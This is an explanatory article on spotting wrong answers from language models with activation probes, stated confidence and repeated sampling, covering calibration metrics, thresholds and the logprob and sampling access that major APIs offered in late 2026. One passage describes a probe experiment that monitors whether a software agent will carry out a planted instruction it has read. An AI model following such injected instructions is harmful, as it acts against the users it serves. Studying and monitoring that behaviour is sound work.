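# Detecting language model errors with probes, stated confidence or repeated sampling: access, compute and latency

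## Three signals that a model's answer may be wrong

A language model's wrong answers read much like its right ones. To tell them apart, researchers look for an *error signal*, a number computed for each answer that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) sorts most current methods into three families. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes the model's internal state as input. *Verbalized confidence* is the model's own statement, in words or as a number, of how likely its answer is to be right. *Sampling consistency* is how much several answers to the same question agree. A user may be able to obtain some of these signals but not others, and the compute required can differ by a factor of ten.

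Part of the need for a separate signal comes from how developers test models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses therefore outscores an otherwise identical one that declines when unsure, so developers who tune for the benchmarks end up tuning for confident guesses.

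### One wrong answer, three signals

The same paper opens with a test of DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers asked it three times for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to give a date only if it knew. The model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

A probe could estimate whether the answer 3 July is wrong from an *activation* (also called a hidden state), the vector of numbers that the model computes at a given layer for a given piece of text. An engineer with a copy of the model saves one such vector while the model handles the question and feeds it to the probe, which was trained on earlier answers that somebody had marked right or wrong. A hypothetical score of 0.86 would mean an estimated 86% chance that the answer is wrong. Kalai and colleagues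 could not have run a probe this way because they used the DeepSeek app, which shows users text but not activations. Anyone who downloads the model can run one.

Verbalized confidence requires access only to the conversation. The user asks how sure the model is, and it writes "90% sure". This implies a 0.10 probability of error, which is misleadingly low because this answer is wrong.

For sampling consistency, the user sends the same question ten times. The model picks its words partly at random, so the replies can differ. Suppose 3 July comes back twice and eight other dates once each. The most common answer appears in two of the ten replies, which gives a confidence of 20%, or an error signal of 0.80. Dates in a fixed format are easy to compare. Free prose is harder because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Paris" and "It's Paris". One remedy is to group the replies by meaning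 before measuring their spread, which gives the *semantic entropy*.

Disagreement between samples detects confabulations, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) define in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They distinguish these from errors a model repeats because its training data contained them. Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, calls a confident wrong answer that appears in every sample "entrenched". Such an answer looks safe because the samples agree. Kalai and colleagues give a milder case, in which they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, but the correct answer is 1. Since it gave only two different answers, at least five of the ten replies must have matched, so sampling would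 give this answer a much higher confidence score than the birthday answer. A probe is not limited in the same way, because it can be trained on repeated errors as well as arbitrary ones.

### How a model produces text

The compute and latency of each signal depend on how a model generates text. A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and one run of the network is a *forward pass*. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) describes two phases of generation. In the first, called prefill, the network processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first output token. In the second, called decoding, each forward pass takes the token just produced and generates the next one, until the model produces a special token that marks the end. A 40-token answer therefore takes one pass over the prompt and 39 further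 passes.

The passes that generate a single answer must run one after another, however much hardware is available, because each output token depends on the ones before it (*Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference*, 2025). Servers keep intermediate results for earlier tokens in memory, and a later request that begins with the same text can reuse them (*PrefillOnly*, 2025). API providers use this for *prompt caching*, which bills a repeated prompt at a lower input price. The reuse covers only the prompt, so the model must still generate every output token afresh.

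Waiting time has the same structure, with a delay before the first token (time in the queue plus time to process the prompt) and then a roughly constant interval for each later token. If the first token takes half a second and each later one 20 milliseconds, a 40-token answer arrives in about 1.3 seconds. Many recent models generate *reasoning tokens* before the visible answer, and the provider bills for them. With a thousand of these, the same answer would take about 21 seconds.

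Asking for a stated confidence adds a few output tokens, or a great many if the model reasons about the request first. Sampling ten answers takes ten decoding phases and about ten times the output tokens of one answer. A server can run the ten in parallel, so the bill may rise tenfold while the wait grows far less. A simple linear probe adds little computation because the model already computes its activations to answer. The probe only multiplies each number in one activation vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. This takes a few thousand multiplications, compared with billions for the forward pass that produced the vector. A probe can also run before the model starts its answer. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, read the activation at the last token of the prompt.

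Each pass also gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which the network uses to choose the next token. The logarithm of a token's probability is its *log-probability*, or *logprob*. A token with probability 0.9 has a logprob of about −0.11, and one with probability 0.5 has a logprob of about −0.69. Adding them gives −0.80, which corresponds to a probability of 0.45 for the two tokens in a row. Some APIs return logprobs with the text. Logprobs require no extra passes, but they reflect uncertainty about phrasing as well as about the fact. Even with no uncertainty about the capital of France, a model may split its probability between several ways of writing the answer.

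### Ranking answers and giving honest percentages

An error signal can be judged on ranking and on calibration, and it can do well on one while failing the other. The usual measure of ranking is *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and the actual rate of right answers, so 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be right.

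Suppose a model answers ten questions, six rightly and four wrongly, and three scorers each assign a confidence to every answer.

| Scorer | Confidence in the six right answers | Confidence in the four wrong answers | AUROC | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 60% for all six | 60% for all four | 0.50 | Yes |
| Overconfident | 99% for all six | 95% for all four | 1.00 | No |
| Moderate | 80% for four, 40% for two | 80% for one, 40% for three | 0.71 | Yes |

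The constant scorer is perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out errors, like a weather forecaster who gives the historical average every day. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) includes a warning about this possibility in its definition of calibration. The overconfident scorer ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but the answers it scores at 95% are never right. For the moderate scorer, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. It scores the right answer higher in 12 pairs, the same in 10 and lower in 2. A tie counts as half, so its AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71.

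Researchers often summarize calibration as one number, the *expected calibration error*. They sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. The constant and moderate scorers both get zero. The overconfident one gets 0.37 if 95% and 99% fall into the same bin and 0.39 if they don't. Lin and colleagues warn about this dependence on bin choice. The *Brier score* uses no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. The constant scorer gets 0.24, the overconfident one 0.36 and the moderate one 0.20, because the Brier score improves with both calibration and separation.

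A signal with a poor Brier score can still be the most useful of the three. An engineer can use answers already marked right or wrong to fit a correction that maps the overconfident scorer's 95% to near zero and leaves its 99% high, which makes that scorer nearly perfect. No such correction helps the constant scorer, because it gives every answer the same number. How well the correction works depends on whether the marked answers resemble those the model will give in use.

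A signal can get a high AUROC on a test that pools many questions just by tracking which questions are hard. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) separates this test from a harder one that compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question, where question difficulty is no help. Which test matters depends on the use. Knowing which questions are hard helps a company decide which customer questions to pass to its staff, but it doesn't help a system choose between two answers to the same question.

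### What people do with an error signal

Most commonly, the operator sets a confidence threshold and lets the model's answer through if confidence reaches it. Otherwise, the operator withholds the answer or sends it elsewhere. *GLiDE* (2026) describes the result with two quantities. *Coverage* is the share of questions the system answers automatically, and *selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. With the moderate scorer and a threshold of 80%, the system answers five of the ten questions and gets one wrong, so coverage is 50% and selective risk is 20%. If it answered all ten, the risk would be 40%.

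*GLiDE* also distinguishes deferral, which the operator imposes afterwards with any threshold, from abstention, where the model has learned to answer "I don't know". The birthday prompt invited the model to abstain, but it gave a date anyway. Deferral still works then if the signal is reasonably reliable.

The threshold for checking an answer depends on the costs of errors and checks. If a wrong answer costs an operator $20 and a human check costs $2, checking is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds 10%, because the expected loss is then more than $2. Ghosh and colleagues used a similar rule in one of their prompts: the model scores +1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing, so answering is worthwhile only if its chance of being right is above two-thirds. Both rules depend on calibrated probabilities. The overconfident scorer would give each of its four wrong answers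 a 5% chance of error, so all four would go unchecked. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) applies a similar calculation to support tickets and withholds doubtful ones from automatic routing.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. If the reviewer in the example gets 5% of cases wrong, a check effectively costs $3, and the break-even chance of error rises from 10% to 15%. *READY or Not* (2026) counts the outcome of human review as part of a system's measured reliability, because the deferral rate doesn't show what happens to the deferred cases. Lin and colleagues point out that software agents also take actions, and some mistaken actions are harder to undo than others. An agent may be as likely to email the wrong person as to open the wrong file, but only the second mistake is easy to undo. A single risk threshold would treat the two alike.

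The second opinion can also come from a stronger model. In a *cascade*, the system runs a low-compute signal on every answer to choose which ones get a more compute-intensive check. *UCCI* (2026) first converts the signal into a calibrated error probability, then sets the threshold for sending requests to the larger model.

In an audit, the auditor gives a model questions with known answers and records how often it is wrong, and how often it is wrong with no warning from the signal. No answers need to be withheld. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audits an Apple model that runs on the user's device in this way. It compares signals available from a single answer, including stated confidence, with agreement across five samples, and scores them all against the same correctness labels.

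### Four resources and three parties

Access matters first, because a signal is unusable without it. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) acknowledges that people who cannot read the model's activations cannot use its probe. Stated confidence and repeated sampling need only the model's text. Compute and latency matter next, and a signal that needs a lot of compute can still be fast, as with the ten samples run in parallel.

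People planning error detection tend to overlook the need for *labeled examples*, answers already marked right or wrong. A probe for errors normally learns from them, though Lin and colleagues also mention unsupervised variants, which look for a direction in the activations that corresponds to truth without using labels. Semantic entropy can also be computed without labels, which Farquhar and colleagues consider an advantage because a classifier trained on examples assumes that future questions will resemble past ones. But anyone who wants to turn semantic entropy into a percentage, measure its AUROC or set a threshold with a known error rate still needs labels. Labels also contain mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues had people check 200 automatically graded outputs and found five disagreements, all correct mathematical answers that the software had marked wrong because of their formatting.

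Three parties hold these resources in different amounts. The *developer* that trained a model has its weights and activations and can compute all three signals, subject to cost. An *API user*, such as a company building a product on another company's model, gets text and, from some providers, logprobs, and pays for every extra token. A company that runs an open model on its own machines has, for this purpose, the same access as a developer. An *external auditor* examines another organization's model with whatever access the developer grants, which may be no more than a customer gets. A lack of labels usually limits auditors more than latency does, since they must grade every answer they count and no customer is waiting for the reply.

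## Levels of access, and what commercial APIs returned in late 2026

Researchers usually sort access to a model into three kinds. With *black-box* access, a user sees only text. *Gray-box* access adds some internal quantities, such as logprobs, and *white-box* access adds activations and weights. These labels miss some differences that determine whether a user can compute a given error signal, such as whether a black-box API lets the user set how random the answers are. Dividing access into five levels separates these cases better.

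| Level | What the user can get or set | Error signals it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The visible answer, under the provider's own settings | Verbalized confidence; agreement between repeated answers; probes on a reader model |
| Text with sampling control | Temperature and related settings | Agreement at a chosen degree of randomness; rough token probabilities, by counting |
| Logprobs | The chosen token's probability, perhaps with a few alternatives | Answer likelihood; first-token entropy; P(True) |
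| Activations | Vectors from some of the model's layers | Probes on the model itself |
| Full weights | A copy of the model | All of these, at any layer and for every token in the vocabulary |

A *reader model* is an open model that somebody runs over another model's text in order to probe the reader's own activations.

*Temperature* sets how random the answers are. The network gives each candidate token a raw score, the *logit*, and the server divides the logits by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three tokens, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At 0 the server always picks the most likely token, which is called *greedy decoding*. Two other settings remove unlikely tokens before the server samples one. *Top-k* keeps the k most likely tokens, and *top-p*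 keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities total at least p. In an example from Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, three tokens have probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a top-p of 0.5 leaves only the first two.

A user who controls these settings can estimate a token's probability by counting how many replies begin with it. At temperature 1 with no cut-off, a token with probability 0.7 should begin 70 of 100 replies, give or take nine. An API that returns logprobs gives the exact probability with a single reply.

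Activations and weights are separate levels because a provider could return activation vectors without releasing the weights. It could also run a probe on its own servers and return only the score, which would let customers with text-only access use a probe. Having a copy of the weights also keeps the model the same. A provider can change or withdraw a model behind an API, and a threshold tuned on the old model may then fail.

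### What logprobs add

Adding up or averaging logprobs over a whole answer works poorly for names, because the later words in a name are often easy to predict from the earlier ones. In *Log probabilities*, a guide by Together AI, a company that hosts open models, a model listing things to do in New York gives "New" a logprob of about −0.40, or a probability of 67%. It then gives "York" a probability of 99.9998%, only because "York" usually follows "New". In an example from *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025), the question is about Obama and the answer is "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone". Confidence is near zero up to "Harry Potter" and close to its maximum from "Philosopher" onward. Long wrong names therefore tend to get high average confidence.

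The first token of the answer avoids this problem because no earlier answer tokens make it more likely. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) found that, among logprob-based measures, entropy most clearly separated the first token of a hallucinated passage from the tokens after it. None of the measures worked reliably at every position.

*Entropy* here measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the candidates for one token. It is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero if one token has all the probability and log K if K tokens share it equally. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, turned this into a confidence score. They generate one greedy answer and find its first token with content, skipping spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:". They then take the 100 likeliest tokens at that position, rescale their probabilities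 to add up to 1, and compute

φ = 1 − H / log 100.

A score of 1 means that one token has all the probability. If ten tokens share it equally, the score is 0.5. For the birthday question, a model that has no information about the date might spread its probability evenly over 31 days of the month, which gives a score of 0.25 if each day is one token.

Gabriel and Wang tested the score on 1,000 short factual questions from each of two datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) answered from memory, and a larger Qwen model graded the answers. For comparison, the researchers sampled ten more answers per question at temperature 0.7 and measured how many agreed with the greedy answer by exact text, by first words and by meaning. For agreement in meaning, a separate model judged whether two answers imply each other. The researchers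 also asked each model to state its confidence from 0 to 100. The table gives the average AUROC over the three models.

| Signal | Answers generated per question | PopQA | TriviaQA | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 1 | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |
| Agreement on first word | 11 | 0.802 | 0.703 | 0.752 |
| Agreement on exact text | 11 | 0.834 | 0.748 | 0.791 |
| Agreement by meaning | 11 | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
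| First-token confidence | 1 | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |

First-token confidence requires about 1/11 of the generation that sampling does, before counting the model that compares meanings.

The score's lead in accuracy is less secure than the averages suggest. Gabriel and Wang repeatedly resampled the test questions to check whether its lead over agreement by meaning would persist. The lead was statistically significant in three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so they claim only that the score matches agreement by meaning. With Qwen on TriviaQA, verbalized confidence did slightly better than the score, at 0.774 against 0.772. They also note that a Qwen model used as judge may favor Qwen's answers.

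First-token confidence and agreement by meaning had a correlation of 0.54 to 0.76, and a classifier that combined them gained only 0.021 AUROC on average over first-token confidence alone. So on short factual questions, the ten extra samples mostly repeat information already in the first token's probabilities. The largest gain, 0.045, came with Mistral on TriviaQA, where answers are longer and vary more in wording.

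Wrong answers tend to be longer, so the researchers checked whether the score only tracks answer length. Once they controlled for correctness, the correlation with length nearly vanished on PopQA, but a weak correlation of about −0.18 remained on TriviaQA for Llama and Mistral.

A single token can also miss doubt that shows up later in the answer. If a model's probability is split between John Adams and John Quincy Adams, the first token looks certain because both answers begin with "John". Gabriel and Wang acknowledge that the score doesn't detect confident falsehoods either. They didn't test it on long answers, large models or proprietary models.

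### P(True)

Another logprob signal, *P(True)*, is the probability the model gives to the word "True" when asked whether its own answer is right. After getting an answer, the user sends a second request that contains the question and the answer and asks the model to reply with "True" or "False". The user then reads the logprobs of the two words instead of the reply. If "True" has a logprob of −0.36 and "False" −1.20, the probabilities are 0.70 and 0.30, so P(True) is 0.70.

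Unlike verbalized confidence, P(True) does not require the model to produce a number. It also avoids the problem with names, because the whole answer is already in the prompt when the model judges it. It takes one extra pass over the question and answer, ending with a single output token. P(True) can still be high for a wrong answer, for example when the model learned the error from its training data. Gabriel and Wang did not include P(True) in their comparison, so their results do not show how it ranks against first-token confidence.

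A user without logprobs can approximate P(True) by sending the second request 20 times and taking the fraction of replies that are "True". If P(True) is 0.7, the estimate is typically off by about 0.1.

### Cases that fall between the levels

*Hidden reasoning.* Users of many models cannot read the reasoning tokens they pay for. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* describes "thought signatures", encrypted versions of the model's reasoning that a developer receives and must send back with the next request. The developer cannot read them, so for error detection this is text-only access.

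Hidden reasoning also changes what a logprob means. Suppose a model reasons before answering and the API returns logprobs only for the visible answer. If the reasoning has settled on 3 July, the model may write that date with a probability of 0.99. It may do so even if only six of ten runs settle on 3 July, which makes agreement between the runs 60%. The model's overall probability for an answer is an average over all the reasoning it might have written, but a logprob from one run covers only the reasoning in that run. First-token confidence would have the same weakness. Gabriel and Wang's results come from models that answered directly, so they would need a new test before being applied to models that reason first.

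Anthropic lets developers request a summary of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning through a display setting, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Users can search the summary for signs of doubt, but it may leave out doubts that were in the reasoning. Running a reader model over the summary yields activations for the summary's wording, which can differ a lot from that of the original reasoning. Summaries therefore give users more text but the same level of access.

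An API may return log probabilities for only the 5 or 20 most likely tokens, or for only the token the model chose. This limit hardly affects P(True). If "False" is missing from the top five and the fifth token has a probability of 0.002, then "False" has a probability of at most 0.002. The chosen token's probability is useful even alone, because a model that replies "False" with a probability of 0.6 cannot give "True" more than 0.4.

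Having fewer token probabilities affects entropy more. With 100 tokens, an even spread over 20 candidates scores 0.35 and an even spread over 31 scores 0.25. With only the top 20 and log 20 in the formula, both score 0. An operator who only wants to flag doubtful answers would flag both, so the top 20 may be enough. But the scores are on a different scale, so a threshold chosen for 100 tokens won't transfer. With the chosen token alone, a user cannot compute the entropy and has to use that token's probability instead.

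### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered

By late 2026 the three largest American providers had withdrawn most of these controls from their strongest models. The table shows what their developer guides described on the dates given. The OpenAI entries come from *Using GPT-6* and the Google entries from *What's new in Gemini 4 Argon*.

| Model | Date of guide | Can the user turn reasoning off? | Temperature and top-p | Logprobs |
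|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 25 November 2026 | No | Developers must remove them | Developers must remove them |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 25 November 2026 | Yes | Only with reasoning off | Only with reasoning off |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 25 November 2026 | No | Developers should omit them; some values return an error | Not among the listed settings |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 23 October 2026 | No | The server ignores them | Not among the listed settings |

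OpenAI requires developers to remove temperature, top-p and the logprob parameters from their requests unless a setting called reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra, the company's strongest model, and GPT-6.1 Sol do not support "none", so their users have text-only access. Users of GPT-6.1 Terra can turn reasoning off, but OpenAI recommends starting at medium effort. An application that follows this advice cannot get logprobs for the answers it serves. Its developer could send each question again with reasoning off and read the logprobs of that answer, but the two answers may differ.

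The restriction predates GPT-6. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer had to stop using logprobs as a confidence measure after moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. Another replied that OpenAI had not offered them for any of its reasoning models, from o1-preview on.

Even where an API accepts the parameter, it may return less than a signal requires. In another thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer tested four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. All four returned the chosen token's logprob, but when asked for two or more alternatives, GPT-5.1 returned up to five and the other three produced server errors. A later post reports 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but an error from GPT-5.4 mini. These are users' tests of older models, and the fault may have been temporary. An engineer who plans to use entropy should test the exact model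 first.

Adaptive thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2, and a request to disable it returns an error. Anthropic also rejects *prefilled* answers, in which the developer writes the first words of the reply and the model continues from there. Prefilling is useful for error signals because the developer's text can end where the model's next token should be the answer, or "True" or "False". Thinking tokens also count toward the limit on output length, so a request with a small limit can run out before the model writes any visible text. In Anthropic's tests, telling Fable 5.2 to answer without deliberating did not stop it from thinking at medium effort or above.

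Anthropic's list of settings doesn't include logprobs, but this is weaker evidence than a refusal would be, because the list comes from a migration guide, which mainly covers what developers need to change. The prefill and sampling restrictions also apply to Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, but Opus 5 lets developers turn thinking off at high effort or below.

Google ignores any temperature a developer sends to Gemini 4 Argon and returns no error, so a developer who sets it to 0 for a greedy answer gets a randomly sampled one. As of 2 September 2026, Google applies the same policy to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a faster model, according to Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash*. That model returns an error if a request asks for several candidate answers, so sampling ten answers takes ten requests. It also doesn't support prefilled answers. Its default settings are a temperature of 1.0,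 a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* page. Repeated sampling still works with these fixed settings, but the user can't use them to adjust how much the answers vary.

Google had also released Gemini 4 Neon by 23 November, when it appeared in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Neon's settings may differ from Argon's.

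### How Gemini lost its logprobs

Google offered logprobs for a time, and its documents and forum show how they can disappear from a working product. On 16 July 2025 it announced logprobs for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, demonstrated them on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with up to 20 alternatives for each token. In one example the model labels the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as positive, negative or neutral. It gives "Neutral" a logprob of −0.0214, or a probability of 98%. The first token is the whole answer in a task like this, so its probability is close to that of the label. Dong suggested sending a case to a person if the two likeliest labels have similar probabilities.

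In the thread *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, developers soon reported that code which had worked the day before was failing on the Gemini API, Google's simpler interface for developers. One poster dated the change to 24 October, apparently in 2025. Another could still get logprobs through Vertex AI. Google Cloud's page on generation parameters still described logprobs on 21 December 2025.

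Then the newer Gemini models stopped returning logprobs on Vertex AI as well. Posters in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that requests to Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had suddenly begun to return an error saying that the model did not support logprobs. By 30 July 2026, Google Cloud's page no longer had its section on logprobs. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer writing as J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug and noted that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned logprobs. A reply, on the forum by 26 August 2026, said that the 3.X models no longer return them and that this was intended. The thread does not show whether the person who replied works for Google, but the removal of the documentation is consistent with the reply.

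According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Google's changelog, Google deprecated the remaining exceptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, on 2 November 2026. From 1 December it would automatically send requests for 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company with an error threshold based on 2.5 Pro's logprobs would then get answers from a model that doesn't return logprobs.

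The providers have given few reasons for these restrictions. OpenAI lists the parameters to remove without explaining why. Google advises leaving the temperature of Gemini 3 models at 1.0 because, it says, their reasoning is optimized for that value and lower ones can cause looping or worse answers, particularly in mathematics. The only explanation for the missing logprobs is in a forum reply to LossFunctionary, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, which says that the newer Interactions API was "streamlined" to return one best answer without a list of candidates. This doesn't explain why Google stopped returning logprobs for Gemini 3 models through the older API.

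### Hosts of open-weight models

Several companies run open-weight models, which anyone can download, for customers who lack the hardware. These hosts can offer more access than the large providers do. An undated Together AI guide shows how to get logprobs from Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-9B with one extra parameter. The example turns reasoning off, so the first visible token comes straight after the prompt, as it did in Gabriel and Wang's tests.

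Together AI suggests using logprobs in a small cascade. Qwen3.5-9B sorts emails into four categories, and if the probability of the first token is below 0.85, the application sends the email to a stronger model. Clear cases score about 0.99 and ambiguous ones often 0.5 to 0.7. The company warns that logprobs are less useful for open-ended or long answers, and that 0.7 from one model family does not mean the same as 0.7 from another. So a developer who changes models has to choose the threshold again.

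A customer of such a host has gray-box access. To get activations, the customer can download the model and run it on rented hardware, which takes engineering work but no permission beyond the model's license. Customers who need GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 cannot do this.

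## Probes: activation access, labeled data and a small running cost

An engineer who runs an open model, or who works for the developer of a closed one, can read the model's activations and train an error probe on them. The probe takes little computation. Most of the effort goes into obtaining answers marked right or wrong, and some of it must be repeated whenever the model or the kind of question changes.

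### Training a probe step by step

Suppose the engineer wants to flag wrong answers to short factual questions and has a few thousand questions with an answer key. The engineer runs the model on each question at temperature 0 and uses the key to label each reply 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. While the model generates the reply, a *hook* (a few lines of code attached to one layer) saves the activation vector at a chosen token. This gives one vector, h, and one label per question.

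The usual probe is a *logistic regression*, which turns the vector into a probability:

P(wrong | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The vector w holds the learned weights, the *dot product* w · h is the weighted sum of the numbers in h, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of 1.8 gives 0.86, the hypothetical score for the birthday answer. Fitting software looks for the w and b that make the observed labels as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights.

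The penalty matters because a probe can memorize its training examples. A probe that reads a vector of 8,192 numbers has 8,193 adjustable values, which may be more than the number of labeled answers. In *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026), which used 15,090 labeled responses, probes scored 0.087 to 0.202 higher in AUROC on the training responses than on new ones. Compressing each vector to 512 numbers first reduced the gap to about 0.01. Tuning the penalty instead worked about equally well.

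The engineer also has to choose a layer and a token. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) found that probes predicting a model's uncertainty worked best on layers in the middle or later part of the network. For sentence-length answers, the best layer was more often near the middle, which they attribute to the final layers being used mainly to predict the next token. Probes on the last token of the question did slightly worse than probes on the last token of the answer, but they can run before the model writes anything. Rathmayr and colleagues instead average the vectors of all the tokens in the answer. The engineer should compare these options on the training questions or on a separate set, because picking the layer with the best test score makes the probe look better than it is.

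Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built an early probe of this kind by training a classifier on the hidden layers of two models to tell whether a sentence was true or false. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), it was right 71% of the time, compared with 53% for asking the model directly in a prompt with five examples. *Truth is Universal* (2024) adds that the classifier was a small neural network trained only on affirmative sentences. It also describes later work in which a classifier trained only on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, while one trained on both kinds of statement in one topic also worked on other topics. A probe picks up whatever separates the two labels in its training set, so an error probe needs training questions as varied as the ones it will be used on.

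### Where the labels come from

Labeled sets in published work range from about a thousand examples to tens of thousands. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) trained probes for unsafe content and for sentiment on five datasets of 7,000 to about 89,000 examples, and they acknowledge that it remains unclear how few examples would be enough. Rathmayr and colleagues paid nothing for labels because they used RAGTruth, a public benchmark in which people had marked every unsupported passage in answers based on retrieved documents. An operator with a private task would have to pay for labeling. At one minute per answer and $30 an hour, labeling 15,090 answers would take about 250 hours and cost about $7,500, and marking individual passages would take longer.

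Software can do the grading if a task has checkable answers. Kossen and colleagues scored short answers by their word overlap with the answer key and had GPT-4 compare longer ones with it. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, used test cases to label programs. GPT-4o wrote solutions to 1,775 programming problems, and 822 passed all their tests. For the failures, two stronger models tried to produce the smallest repair that passed, and a published solution was the fallback where one existed. Any line that the repair changed counted as wrong. This left 1,368 labeled programs with 152,000 tokens. Each token had its own label, so the probe had far more training examples than programs.

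Automatic labeling can also skew a training set. Gros and Devanbu dropped 407 of the 953 failed programs because they found no repair for them. Most of the dropped programs came from one set of contest-style problems that had no published solutions to use instead. The remaining errors are therefore easier to repair, and a probe trained on them may do worse on programs that are wrong throughout.

### Choosing a threshold

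A trained probe returns a probability, and the operator must decide how high it has to be to trigger an alarm. The engineer settles this on labeled answers that played no part in training. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, works out how many are needed. Suppose an operator accepts false alarms on at most 5% of right answers and wants 95% confidence in that limit. The strictest rule puts the threshold at the highest score among the held-out right answers. Consider the score that exactly 5% of all right answers exceed. The threshold ends up too low only if every held-out answer falls below that score, and for 59 answers the probability of this is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. So the operator needs at least 59. In general the number is

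m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α),

where α is the tolerated false-alarm rate and δ the accepted chance of being wrong about it. A limit of 10% needs 29 right answers and a limit of 1% needs 299. These are bare minimums, because a threshold above every held-out right answer may also be above most wrong ones. With 372 held-out examples on one task, Gao could lower the threshold to the twelfth-highest score and keep the same guarantee.

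The guarantee assumes that the held-out answers are independent and resemble those in use. Ten paraphrases of one question count as one. Gao also gives a case in which the resemblance failed. The task was to predict whether a software agent that had just read a planted instruction would carry it out. A probe that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold set for 5% false alarms it raised no alarms, even on the 38 unsafe cases. The experiment's main probe, which used a single token, raised false alarms on 18.7% of safe cases at a threshold meant for 10%. The test was small, with fewer than the 40 unsafe cases Gao had planned as a minimum. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, so it can be high even when a probe works badly at the few thresholds an operator would accept.

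An operator also has to decide whether an alarm applies to a single answer or a whole conversation. If a probe flags 5% of correct answers and these false alarms are independent, a conversation with ten correct answers has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. A company that sends its staff every conversation with an alarm would then send them about 40% of the ten-answer conversations that contain no errors.

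The share of a probe's flags that are correct depends on how often the model errs. The table shows this for 10,000 answers, assuming the probe flags 60% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 2,100 | 325 | 87% |
| 10% | 600 | 450 | 57% |
| 2% | 120 | 490 | 20% |

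The probe is the same in every row. An operator who replaces a weak model with a strong one will therefore get a larger share of false alarms, even if the new model's probe ranks answers just as well.

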